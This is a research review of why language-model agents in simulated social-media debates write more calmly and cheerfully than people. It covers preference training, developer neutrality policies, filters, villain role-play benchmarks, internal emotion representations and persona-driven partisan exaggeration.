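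None of the five communities was political. The gap in emotional language between agents and people was largest in offmychest, where Reddit users go to vent, and smaller in the philosophy and consciousness communities. A heated argument about abortion is probably more like venting than like a discussion of consciousness, so these figures may understate the gap for political debate.

Studies of Moltbook disagree about whether its agents are unusually neutral. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports that about 80% of posts were emotionally neutral, and *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook* (2026) also found that most expression was neutral. But *MoltNet* (2026), which used a language model to label both agent and human text, found that the human text was more often neutral and that the agents expressed more joy and trust.

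Findings on hostility are more consistent. *MoltNet* found similar amounts of conflict in posts by agents and people, but far more in human comments than in agents' comments. Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts and found that negative posts attracted many more replies than others, but most of those replies were neutral. Both findings matter for simulated debates, which consist largely of replies.

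*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, November 2026) reported a similar result from a controlled simulation. Agents continued real Reddit threads about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships from the same starting points as the human users. With or without personas based on real Reddit users, the agents were more positive and less toxic than the people. Moltbook's agents were even more positive and less toxic.

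The share of neutral text varies with the labelling method, but studies that compare agents with people more consistently find that the agents' posts are less hostile and often more cheerful. In the *Roe* simulation, for example, joy was almost ten times as common as in the tweets. Calling such agents "neutral" is slightly misleading, because many of their posts are pleasant.

Some of Moltbook's cheerfulness may come from what its agents post about and who operates them. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found happiness in 44% of posts about joining in and community customs, but in fewer than 15% of posts on most other themes. People are also friendly when they introduce themselves on a new site. Goyal and colleagues also cite evidence that only a minority of the agents are truly autonomous, so the operators' preferences may account for part of the tone.

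### Why readers take generated threads for real ones

*The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) found that people often can't tell generated threads from real ones, despite these large differences. Participants saw a Reddit post with two sets of comments side by side, one real and one generated, and had to choose the real one. They were right 61% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They did better when the generated comments came from GPT-4o (66%) than when they came from Llama 3 (56%).

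This is compatible with a large difference in emotion. Suppose that 20% of human comments are angry but only 5% of generated ones. A reader sees one comment of each kind, picks the angrier one as human, and guesses if neither or both are angry. In 19% of pairs only the human comment is angry (0.2 × 0.95), and the reader is right. In 4% only the generated comment is angry (0.05 × 0.8), and the reader is wrong. In the remaining 77% the reader guesses and is right half the time. The reader's accuracy is therefore

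0.19 + 0.77 / 2 = 0.575

Suppose 200 of 1,000 human comments are angry, compared with 50 of 1,000 generated ones. A researcher comparing the two sets would easily notice the difference, but a reader who relied on anger to tell whether a person or a model wrote each comment would be right only 57.5% of the time. Most human comments aren't angry, so a calm comment gives the reader little reason to suspect a model wrote it.

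Longer threads should make the task easier. In this example, a reader who counted the angry comments would be right about 81% of the time with eight comments on each side. The participants improved less than that. For Llama 3, the accuracy implied by Bouleimen and colleagues' regression was about 49% with one comment, 66% with eight and 55% with sixteen, although only the eight-comment result differed significantly from the one-comment result. The researchers suggest that readers lose focus in very long threads. The difference in anger may also have been smaller than in the example.

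The topics may explain this. Bouleimen and colleagues chose posts that weren't sensitive, including questions about what to cook with feta and whether you can take your shoes off in a theatre. People rarely get angry about such things, so the models had little anger to reproduce. The closest thing to a political argument was a question about whether the world would accept a prenatal pill that guaranteed heterosexual children. The paper reports accuracy by model and thread length, but not by topic, so we don't know whether readers were more accurate on that question.

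The prompt also hid some of the usual signs of a chatbot, with instructions not to express agreement or reassure anyone, to include some typos, and to leave out most final full stops. The generated comments had roughly the same number of words as the real ones and the same pattern of who replied to whom. These features make a comment look more like a Reddit comment, but they don't make it angrier.

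Readers seem to have paid more attention to style than to emotion. When the researchers asked participants how they had recognised the generated threads, 82.5% of the 58 most accurate mentioned style, most often the formality or tone of the writing. (The paper's text and table disagree about which of the two was more common.) Only about 12% mentioned a lack of swearing or emotional language.

Generated comments also resemble each other more than human comments do, which a reader who sees only a handful can't notice. Chakraborty and colleagues measured the average similarity in meaning between pairs of comments and found 0.225 for people, 0.458 for agents with personas and 0.541 for agents without them.

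Software can learn to use patterns like these from thousands of labelled examples. Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier that told Moltbook texts from Reddit texts with 95% accuracy, though differences between the two sites may have helped it. Münker and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell apart replies from humans, the original model and the model with extra training. Its F1 score was 0.80 for the original model's replies in English, but only about 0.65 for each of the other two kinds. Bouleimen and colleagues also cite a software-based Turing test in which generated replies differed from human ones most persistently in emotion and style.

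## How training makes a calm, balanced voice the default

In those comparisons, models from several companies kept a calm tone, with and without personas. One thing they share is post-training, which can turn raters' mild preference for calm answers into a strong habit. OpenAI and Anthropic also test their models for political neutrality. But the models can still write furious characters when prompted to, so training seems to have changed what they write by default more than what they can write.

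### From example answers to a reward

Post-training usually starts with people, or another model, writing good responses to a large set of prompts. The developer then trains the base model to predict those responses token by token. Suppose one prompt asks whether states should be free to ban abortion, and the example response sets out the main arguments on each side in a measured tone. Each training step on that response makes its words and tone a little more probable.

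OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, explains that they are trained on conversations in which the model plays only one participant, called the assistant. Such a model therefore writes Maria's posts in the assistant's turn, where it has learned to sound like an assistant.

The developer then collects comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Sometimes the rater is another model that applies the developer's written rules. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The usual assumption is that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

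P(raters prefer the calm reply) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_calm − r_angry)))

If the scores are equal, raters are split 50–50. If the calm reply scores one unit higher, they prefer it 73% of the time.

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. (Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The best-known way of doing this, direct preference optimisation, starts from the same objective.)

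### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the earlier model's probability of writing reply y, q(y) the new model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The developer wants the q that makes this as large as possible:

Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the new model behaves exactly like the old one and grows as their behavior differs more. β sets the weight of the penalty for that difference.

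To find the best q, consider moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another. Adding probability to reply y changes the objective at the rate r(y) − β ln[q(y)/p(y)] − β. At the optimum this rate has to be the same for every reply, since otherwise the model could gain by shifting probability from a reply with a low rate to one with a high rate. So r(y) − β ln[q(y)/p(y)] equals some constant, and rearranging gives

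q(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose Maria's two replies to Tom are the only two possible. The earlier model writes the angry reply with probability 0.30, the angry reply's reward is one unit below the calm reply's, and β is 0.5. Only the difference in reward matters, so we can set the calm reply's reward to 0 and the angry reply's to −1. The angry reply's weight is then 0.30 × exp(−2), or about 0.041, and the calm reply's is still 0.70. The new probability of the angry reply is 0.041/0.741, or about 0.055.

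In this invented case, raters preferred the angry reply in 27% of comparisons, yet the trained model writes it only about one time in 18. That rate depends heavily on the penalty setting, β. The angry reply would have a probability of 0.14 with β at 1, and below 0.01 with β at 0.25.

Training like this can also make the remaining anger milder. Suppose the earlier model writes calm replies 70% of the time, irritated ones 20% and furious ones 10%, and that raters mark irritation down by half a unit and fury by one and a half. With β at 0.5, irritated and furious replies together fall from 30% to about 10% of the total. The furious share of those replies also falls, from a third to about one in sixteen, which a count of angry posts would not show.

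The reward depends on the prompt, though. If a prompt asks for a furious nurse, a sensible rater should prefer the angry reply. Reversing the one-unit gap in the two-reply example raises the angry reply's probability from 0.30 to 0.76. The same objective can therefore teach a model to be calm when it speaks as itself and furious when it plays a character, if the developer's training data reward both. How the model plays a persona such as Maria depends on how many prompts of that kind the raters saw and which replies they preferred. If they saw few, the habits the model learned as an assistant will probably carry over.

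Actual training only approximates this solution, and developers of commercial models rarely publish their β or their comparisons. The calculation shows that a mild preference among raters is enough to change a model's tone a lot, but it explains the calm tone of real models only if their raters had that preference.

### What raters and developers favour

Most of the evidence on that point is indirect. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) summarises the closest thing to a demonstration, a study by Soligo and colleagues (2026). They measured how much distress two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 expressed, in both base and assistant versions, and then reduced it with preference optimisation. So comparisons between answers can train a model to express less of a negative emotion. But distress differs from anger at a political opponent,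 and the researchers were trying to reduce it, so their result doesn't establish that ordinary raters do the same thing by accident.

Developers also adjust tone on purpose. In February 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant to make its responses "more measured and grounded in tone", according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. In October 2025 OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant, training it to recognise signs of distress in users and help de-escalate the conversation. In a simulation, a post that says "I can't sleep, I'm so angry about this ruling" reaches the model as part of a prompt and may resemble a message from an upset user, which could prompt the same soothing manner. Nobody seems to have tested this on simulated posts, and the simulations that run on GPT-4o-mini use a model older than both updates.

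Users also have reasons to reward neutrality. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models take a more neutral stance, and more users trusted the result. A company that trains on its users' judgements would therefore tend to get more neutral answers to political questions. However, this finding concerns stance rather than tone, and Hall's users were judging a chatbot's answers. People may want those to be neutral even if they enjoy a fierce argument between two people.

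Public opinion and company rules agree less on politics than on most subjects. OpenAI compared people's judgements of model answers with rankings from a model that applied the Model Spec. People agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time on average, and agreement on the principle of objectivity was high. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If a developer uses written rules to produce the reward, the model's manner in a political debate may reflect those rules more than the public's preferences.

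### Neutrality as company policy

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. A user or developer can override a "user-level" default, but only explicitly. Context alone can override a "guideline". In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says defaults are needed because a model must, for example, reconcile a neutral political stance with helping someone explore ideas freely.

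*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a guide to the February 2025 version, lists two user-level defaults: "Assume an objective point of view" and present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. The bans on abuse and on hateful content about protected groups are higher-level rules that users can't switch off.

Under rules like these, a researcher can get a partisan agent by asking for one. The explicit instruction "You oppose letting states ban abortion" overrides the neutral stance but doesn't mention tone, so the model may keep its usual one. The pirate example suggests that a role can change the tone by implication, because pirates have a familiar way of talking. It is much less clear whether "a 34-year-old nurse" would swear at strangers. This would explain why agents in many simulations take opposing sides but discuss them like colleagues. The fixed rules also limit how hostile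 an agent can be. Maria can be livid about the ruling, but a realistic sample of angry posts would include some slurs and abuse that an OpenAI model isn't supposed to write for anyone.

OpenAI has updated the Model Spec several times since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't address, so the company has reorganised the document around five values. The release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also changed some default behaviours and, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, dropped most of the rules about style.

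Fewer style rules might eventually leave more room for heated characters, but there is no strong reason to expect a sudden change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. Rewriting a public document also doesn't retrain the models in existing simulations, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its models did not yet fully follow it.

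The company's test for political bias gives a more concrete idea of what it discourages. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that ran from charged liberal to charged conservative. One of the charged conservative prompts begins "Our country is being invaded, and we're losing control." A version of GPT-5 then graded each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

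- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating, which means mirroring and amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side and leaving out others, unless the user asked for one side
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

Maria's angry reply would score badly on this evaluation because it presents a political opinion in the first person, gives only one side and treats the other side's motives with contempt. Even her calm reply has the first two faults. The evaluation concerns ChatGPT's answers to users and was not meant for role-play, but OpenAI writes that it built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. A model with plenty of practice at avoiding these faults, and little at committing them in character, could easily avoid them in a simulation too.

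OpenAI's policy allows the model to mirror a user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. The models were close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted prompts, but emotionally charged prompts produced moderate bias, and charged liberal prompts had the strongest effect. Emotional escalation was one of the three most common forms of bias, along with personal opinions and one-sided coverage, so heated input can evidently produce somewhat heated output even from a model trained to be neutral. The amounts were small, though, with worst average scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

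Anthropic tests its models for even-handedness by having Claude grade pairs of responses. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 also graded a subsample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the Claude graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt had asked. Some graders can therefore rate a bland answer as fair, and training on their grades would reward blandness.

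A model can be even-handed without being calm. If it wrote equally furious posts for Maria and Tom, it would be treating the two sides alike. The policies therefore better explain why a model with no persona doesn't take sides than why a partisan agent is so polite.

### Refusals, softened wording and filters

Safety measures can make a simulated debate calmer in three ways, and each leaves different evidence in the data. For example, a researcher might ask for a post in which Maria expresses contempt for Tom's side.

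The model may refuse and write, out of character, that it can't produce abusive content. A refusal is easy to find in the logs because Maria suddenly sounds like a chatbot. The model may instead soften the wording, so that Maria's post keeps her position but loses the contempt. Or a filter, a separate program that checks text entering or leaving the model, may block the post. The log then has a gap or an error message in place of the post, but the filter doesn't change the posts it lets through.

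Blocking angry posts and softening them can produce almost the same final mix of emotions. Say that an unrestricted model would write 300 angry posts out of 1,000. If a filter blocks 200 of them, 100 of the remaining 800 posts are angry, or 12.5%. If the model softens 200 of them instead, 100 of 1,000 are angry, or 10%. The 200 missing posts would be much better evidence of blocking than the small difference in percentages. The lack of any count of blocked messages therefore matters a lot for Yang and colleagues' theory that the provider froze their more extreme agents.

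Refusals may also have become harder to spot. In September 2025, according to its release notes, OpenAI changed its models' refusal style to "safe completion", which it expected to make responses near safety limits more helpful and transparent. Where an older model would have declined to write Maria's post, a newer one may write as much of it as the rules allow. That is better for most users, but a researcher who would have noticed a refusal now gets a mild post that looks like any other. If the model explains what it left out, the researcher can search for the explanation.

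Systems outside the model affect what it produces. According to the same notes, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. ChatGPT has also used a router that passes sensitive parts of a conversation to a different model. A researcher who sees only the final text may not know that any of this has happened.

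However, filters can't be the main cause of calm agents in every case. Münker and colleagues retrained Qwen3 8B themselves, which requires access to the model's parameters, so they presumably ran it without a company's filter. Before the retraining, its replies were still more positive than people's. A model keeps its post-training wherever it runs, and softened wording is the only one of the three effects that changes the tone of messages without removing any.

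### How well models play hostile characters

If post-training had made models incapable of hostility, they should play villains poorly. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. The researchers gave each model a description of the character and the scene and instructed it to act as an expert actor. They chose that framing to separate bad acting from refusals to take the part.

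A language model then compared the performance with the character's listed traits and deducted 1 to 5 points for each inconsistency. If D is the total deducted, M the largest single deduction and T the number of turns the character spoke, the score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

The models' average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so selfishness lowered the scores more than the further step to outright malice did.

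Some of that gap could come from the scoring. The formula gives longer exchanges higher scores, and four extra turns add 0.6 points, as much as the difference between paragons and villains. A post-trained judge model may also be worse at recognising a well-played villain. The number of traits a model has to portray is a less likely explanation. Villains had slightly more traits than paragons (an average of 6.8 against 6.2), but egoists had about 6.0, and the models played them much worse than the flawed but good characters.

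How a model fails matters more for political debate than the size of the gap. Yi and colleagues describe a scene in which two scheming rulers, Maeve and Erawan, are supposed to manipulate each other. Claude Opus 4.1 failed by writing too much anger, turning the scene into a shouting match with insults from Maeve and threats of violence from Erawan. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model with the best villain score, wrote a tense battle of wits. The judge deducted 16 points from Claude's version and 8 from GLM's.

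The lists of the easiest and hardest villains support the same conclusion. Francis Begbie from *Trainspotting*, whose traits include violent, impulsive and irritable, was among the easiest, with an average penalty of 1.29. The hardest, a violent but withdrawn and paranoid character from *The Alienist*, averaged 3.88. The traits with the highest penalties among villains were hypocritical, deceitful and selfish. The penalties for individual traits are all close together (3.55 for hypocritical and 3.39 for manipulative, for example), so their exact order means little, but the models could clearly portray open rage.

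Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' low scores at playing villains, and point out that Claude models ranked much lower for villains than for general chat. That is plausible, because a deceitful character lacks honesty and helpfulness. But Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest villain scores, and neither is the paper's example of a model with strong safety training. The researchers also didn't compare any model with a version from before its safety training. Weak acting, or a shortage of convincing liars in the example answers, could produce similar scores.

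Maria is closest to the flawed but good characters, whom the models played nearly as well as the paragons. A prompt that described her fury as vividly as the benchmark describes Begbie's would probably produce a furious post, but most political personas contain nothing like that. The results are more worrying for simulating people who argue in bad faith, by twisting what an opponent said or pretending to be outraged. If models struggle with hypocrisy and deceit, a researcher who asks for more anger might get agents who are angry but still argue sincerely.

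### Whether strong emotion survives inside the model

Researchers have also looked for emotion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) did this for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell repeated the method on Google's Gemma 2 models. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, 12 for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics. Hollowell fed the stories to each Gemma model and averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token onwards. He then subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a direction, or vector, for each emotion, such as "spiteful" or "calm". Finally, he removed patterns that also dominated in emotionally neutral dialogues.

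In Claude, the direction along which these vectors varied most accounted for about 27% of the variance and correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81. The next direction accounted for about 14% and correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

Much of this map exists before a model becomes an assistant. In an earlier study, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), Hollowell found a similar one in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, with correlations of 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. (He didn't count the arousal result as a successful replication, because it appeared only with the full set of emotions and late in the network.)

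In the later study, Hollowell compared base and assistant versions of Gemma 2 in three sizes. He decided in advance that a change in correlation would have to exceed 0.15 to count. On average, tuning raised the valence correlation by 0.056 and lowered the arousal correlation by 0.083. Each change went in the same direction at every size, and a less strict analysis suggests that both were real but small. The lower arousal correlation means that the models' second direction matched human ratings of arousal a little less closely, not that the models became calmer. The distinctions between fury, irritation and calm remained after tuning.

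Post-training can leave the arrangement of a model's emotion vectors unchanged and still change how strongly each one is active. Hollowell reports that, for Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training lowered the activation of "spiteful" more than that of any other emotion and raised "brooding", "gloomy" and "reflective" the most. This looks like a shift from heated emotions to quiet ones, which fits the calm tone of simulated debates but fits their cheerfulness much less well. If agents simply expressed the emotions these vectors represent, the *Roe* simulation should have been full of melancholy, but sadness made up only 1.5% of its messages.

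The shifts also differed between models. In the smallest Gemma, tuning raised "spiteful". In the largest, the ten biggest increases included "resigned", "docile", "indifferent" and "patient", as you might expect of an assistant, but also "anxious" and "mad". The correlation between the largest Gemma's shifts and Claude's was 0.03. The two teams used different prompts and measured at different points in the text, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the idea that post-training calms every model internally in the same way.

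The hostile emotions "vindictive", "vengeful" and "spiteful" moved the most of all 171 emotions on the largest Gemma's map. In the two smaller models, other emotions moved the most, including regret and guilt. Hollowell hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

Together with the villain tests, this makes it more likely that training restrains strong emotion than removes it. Hollowell connects his result to a theory that post-training selects an assistant character from a repertoire the base model already has. On that theory, the furious nurse is still in the repertoire, and a prompt has to bring her out. The acting evidence deserves more weight here than the maps because Begbie's rage appears in the text the models wrote, whereas a model could represent anger well and never use that representation.

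None of the measurements come from a political debate. Sofroniew and colleagues took their readings just before the assistant began to answer a mixture of neutral and challenging prompts. Hollowell used neutral dialogues and stories by Claude, and did not alter the activations or measure what the models wrote. To test whether training restrains anger or removes it, researchers would have to give Maria's persona and Tom's post to the base and assistant versions of one model, record the "angry" vector while each version writes her reply, and have people rate the anger in the replies. If the vector were equally active in both versions but readers found the assistant's reply milder, the training would be holding back the expression of anger. If the vector were also weaker in the assistant version, researchers could next try a prompt that tells Maria how angry she is.

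## How personas produce mildness or caricature

A persona can also make an agent more toxic than the person it imitates, so agents are not always calmer than real people. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) used six models to imitate 1,186 real users of X during the 2024 US presidential election. When the prompt contained a user's own tweets, some of the models wrote toxic replies more often than the users had.

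### The same users with two different prompts

Each agent answered the same tweets that its user had answered, about 3,900 in all. The researchers estimated each user's politics by using a classifier to score 50 of their earlier tweets as +1 (pro-Republican), −1 (pro-Democratic) or 0 (neutral), then averaging the scores. They counted users above 0.25 as Republicans and those below −0.25 as Democrats.

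The thin prompt contained only this average and a note on how to read it. The rich prompt replaced the average with the user's name, bio and 30 past tweets. Both set a limit of 100 characters for the reply. The models were a larger and a smaller one each from Google, Mistral (French) and DeepSeek (Chinese).

About 5% of the human replies had a toxicity score above 0.6. All six models wrote few toxic replies with the thin prompt. Toxicity rose with the rich prompt, and both Google models exceeded the human 5%. Münker and colleagues gave their agents three of a user's replies to imitate, but the agents still sounded more positive than the user. The two results don't conflict, because that study used a different model and measured emotion instead of toxicity. A model could easily write both more cheerful and more abusive replies than a person does.

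The rich prompt changed the agents' stances even more than their tone. When DeepSeek played Republicans, about 45% of its replies were pro-Republican with the thin prompt and 95% with the rich one. When it played neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%.

Real partisans often reply without taking a side, so the 95% isn't necessarily a sign of good imitation. About 48% of the human replies were neutral in the counts in the paper's supplement, which seem to sort replies by the classifier's label. DeepSeek's replies were 54% neutral with the thin prompt and under 8% neutral with the rich one, and none of the six models exceeded 36% with the rich prompt. DeepSeek's extra partisan replies were nearly all pro-Democratic. Pro-Democratic replies made up 20% of the human total and 63% of DeepSeek's, while pro-Republican ones made up about 30% of both. This seems to conflict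 with Nudo and colleagues' conclusion that models caricature right-leaning users more, although the counts don't show which users' agents wrote the extra replies.

Part of the shift probably comes from the choice of tweets. All 30 came from a dataset about the election, so someone who occasionally mentioned politics appeared in the prompt as a person who talked about nothing else. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a user's general tweets might have given different results.

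Other tests of stance had similar results. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models' endorsements of political messages became markedly more polarised once the models had a partisan persona. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compared short ideological labels with longer persona descriptions. In larger models, the longer descriptions typically moved answers further from the models' default positions.

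### Measuring the overshoot

Nudo and colleagues also compared the toxicity of each generated reply with that of the 30 tweets in its prompt. A reply's percentile is the share of those tweets that are no more toxic than the reply, so 24 out of 30 puts it at the 80th percentile.

If a model imitated the user perfectly, its reply would be like one more random tweet from the same person. The reply's toxicity would then be about equally likely to fall at any percentile, and it would exceed that of all 30 examples one time in 31, or about 3% of the time.

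For nearly all the models, the replies were centred above the 50th percentile of toxicity among the user's tweets in the prompt. The Google models' replies were spread fairly evenly, as they should be, except for a sharp peak at the 100th percentile, where replies were at least as toxic as the worst tweet. The Mistral models' replies bunched toward the middle, so they were seldom as mild as the user's mildest tweets or as harsh as the harshest.

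The percentile measure has two weaknesses. It is relative, so if all of a user's tweets score below 0.05, a reply scoring 0.06 lands at the 100th percentile even though nobody would call it toxic. It also compares replies with tweets in general, and people may be ruder when they answer a political opponent than when they post about the election. If so, their real replies would also be above the 50th percentile. The chart shows percentiles only for generated replies, so we can't tell how much of the overshoot the models added. The 5% comparison doesn't have this problem because it compares replies with replies.

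A model that copies the top of each person's range can make a whole population hostile. Suppose every tweet has a 5% chance of being toxic, whoever writes it. The chance that a set of 30 contains at least one toxic tweet is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

If every agent matched the most toxic tweet in its prompt, 79% of the replies would be toxic, up from 5%. That figure would be lower in practice because toxicity is more concentrated in certain users, and no model overshot every time. But most people have written at least one tweet that is much worse than their usual ones, and a model that treats it as typical will badly misrepresent them.

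### Slogans and hashtags

Nudo and colleagues call this tendency generative exaggeration, meaning that the model amplifies a person's most noticeable traits beyond their real behaviour. In one example, a tweet berated people who refuse to vote for Biden, and a real user replied that people should think before voting for Biden and losing their rights. Google's smaller model, imitating this user from past tweets, began its reply with "Exactly!", as if it agreed with the tweet, and then attacked the "radical left" and "Sleepy Joe". The reply uses slogans that suit a Trump supporter but makes little sense as an answer to the tweet.

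Of the pro-Democratic replies written by humans, 13% contained an emoji and 4% contained a hashtag. The table gives the models' figures, calculated from the supplement.

| Model | Emoji, thin prompt | Emoji, rich prompt | Hashtag, thin prompt | Hashtag, rich prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 32% | 35% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 | 11% | 63% | 51% | 32% |
| Mistral (large) | 26% | 51% | 34% | 51% |
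| Mistral (small) | 87% | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| DeepSeek (large) | 39% | 66% | 83% | 71% |
| DeepSeek (small) | 39% | 59% | 70% | 66% |

Past tweets made emojis more common in five of the six models. Hashtags were already far too common with the thin prompt, and past tweets reduced them in four models. The models presumably associate hashtags with tweets in general, whoever the user is. The thin prompt produced few toxic replies, so an agent can evidently be both a caricature and polite, for example by ending a courteous sentence with #MAGA.

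DeepSeek overused some symbols much more than others. The rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in its replies as in human ones, and hashtags such as #MAGA appeared up to 10 to 15 times as often. The hashtag #oldmantrump was slightly less common than in real tweets.

Nudo and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that slogans and party labels get extra weight in training because they predict the surrounding text well. They also say the exaggeration doesn't come from the prompt's design. This is hard to accept, because changing the prompt took DeepSeek's neutral replies from slightly too common to very rare. The stereotype may well come from training, but the prompt affects how much of it appears.

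### A survey answer becomes an instruction

The personas in Michailidis and colleagues' simulation consist only of statements based on survey answers, with no samples of anyone's writing. Before the simulation started, the researchers gave each agent a questionnaire, asking every question in a separate call so that one answer couldn't influence the next. The agents' answers were already polarised before they had read any posts.

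Besides the feeling thermometer, the questionnaire included questions about whether members of each party were intelligent, honest, generous, hypocritical, selfish or mean. With full personas, every Democratic agent called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every Republican agent said the same of Democrats, although they could have answered "don't know". The survey itself has no comparable questions, but it seems very unlikely that all members of a real party would agree on this.

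Deleting each kind of political line from the personas mainly affected the answers that resembled it. Deleting the love and hate lines, which come from thermometer ratings, narrowed the thermometer gap but didn't change the agents' views of the other party's character. Those views, like the choice of whom to follow, shifted only when the line stating the agent's own party was also deleted.

Even the most reduced personas, which also omitted the respondent's vote, kept the issues the respondent thought most important and a line such as "You consider yourself slightly liberal". With these personas, 46% of Democratic agents said in the questionnaire that they would follow someone from the other party, compared with the 33% of liberals who did so on Twitter. Removing lines therefore made Democratic agents too open-minded, but it brought Republican agents close to the real figure, at 22% compared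 with 20%.

Michailidis and colleagues offer salience as a possible explanation. In a survey, everyone answers the same questions, and the results show where people stand but often not how much they care. Suppose an interviewer asks a real nurse like Maria to rate the Republican Party from 0 to 100. She says 8 and doesn't think about it again for weeks. In her persona this becomes "You hate the Republican Party", and the program puts that line at the top of the prompt every time her agent acts, even though she gave the opinion only because the interviewer asked.

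The rule that turns ratings into lines also adds some distortion. Ratings of 0 and 10 both become "hate", while a rating of 11 produces no line. The rule can therefore produce the same instruction for a respondent with a mild grudge and one with intense loathing.

To test the idea, the researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. Political segregation didn't change. As the researchers removed political lines from the personas, the agents began to sort themselves by soccer instead, which fits the idea that the remaining lines gain influence. But sorting by soccer soon levelled off and never came close to political segregation. If every line were an instruction of equal force, "You hate soccer" should have divided the agents about as sharply as a party label. The models must also draw on something they learned about parties, most likely from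 training text, where partisans fight each other but soccer fans and sceptics don't.

The order of facts in a persona also affects the result. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) had five models choose friends for 100 personas built from survey respondents. Three of the models more strongly favored friends who voted the same way when the persona listed the vote first than when it gave the same facts in a different order.

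In the same study, not every model exaggerated partisanship. The survey asked people how many of their friends and family were Democrats or Republicans, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both Llama models and the larger Qwen model separated the parties too much, in one case by more than a full point. But Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model mostly gave people too few Republican friends, even when the persona was a Republican. Michailidis and colleagues found much the same exaggeration in all four of the models they tried, so it is common.

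### Total dislike in mild prose

An agent that calls every Republican selfish and mean might also write vicious posts, but Michailidis and colleagues don't report how the posts sounded. They measured whom the agents followed and whose posts they shared.

An earlier simulation did measure both. Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, built 500 agents from the same American survey, including their attitudes to political groups and figures, and ran them on GPT-3.5. On one version of the platform, every agent could see popular posts from both parties. The E-I index for comments was −0.70, so only about 15% of comments crossed party lines. The average toxicity score was just 0.13. On a version where agents saw only accounts they followed, the index was −0.89 and toxicity fell to 0.09. (The researchers had assigned those follows partly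 by political similarity, so some of that segregation was built in.)

These agents strongly preferred their own side but mostly wrote politely. This may be because lines in a prompt mainly affect the outputs they resemble. "You hate Donald Trump" affects how the model fills in a feeling thermometer and whose posts it skips. It doesn't show the model how this particular person sounds when angry, so the model keeps the manner it learned in preference training. Thirty of the person's real tweets do provide examples of that anger. Neither team tested this explanation by giving the same agents a hate list, past tweets or both, and then measuring their dislike and their tone separately.

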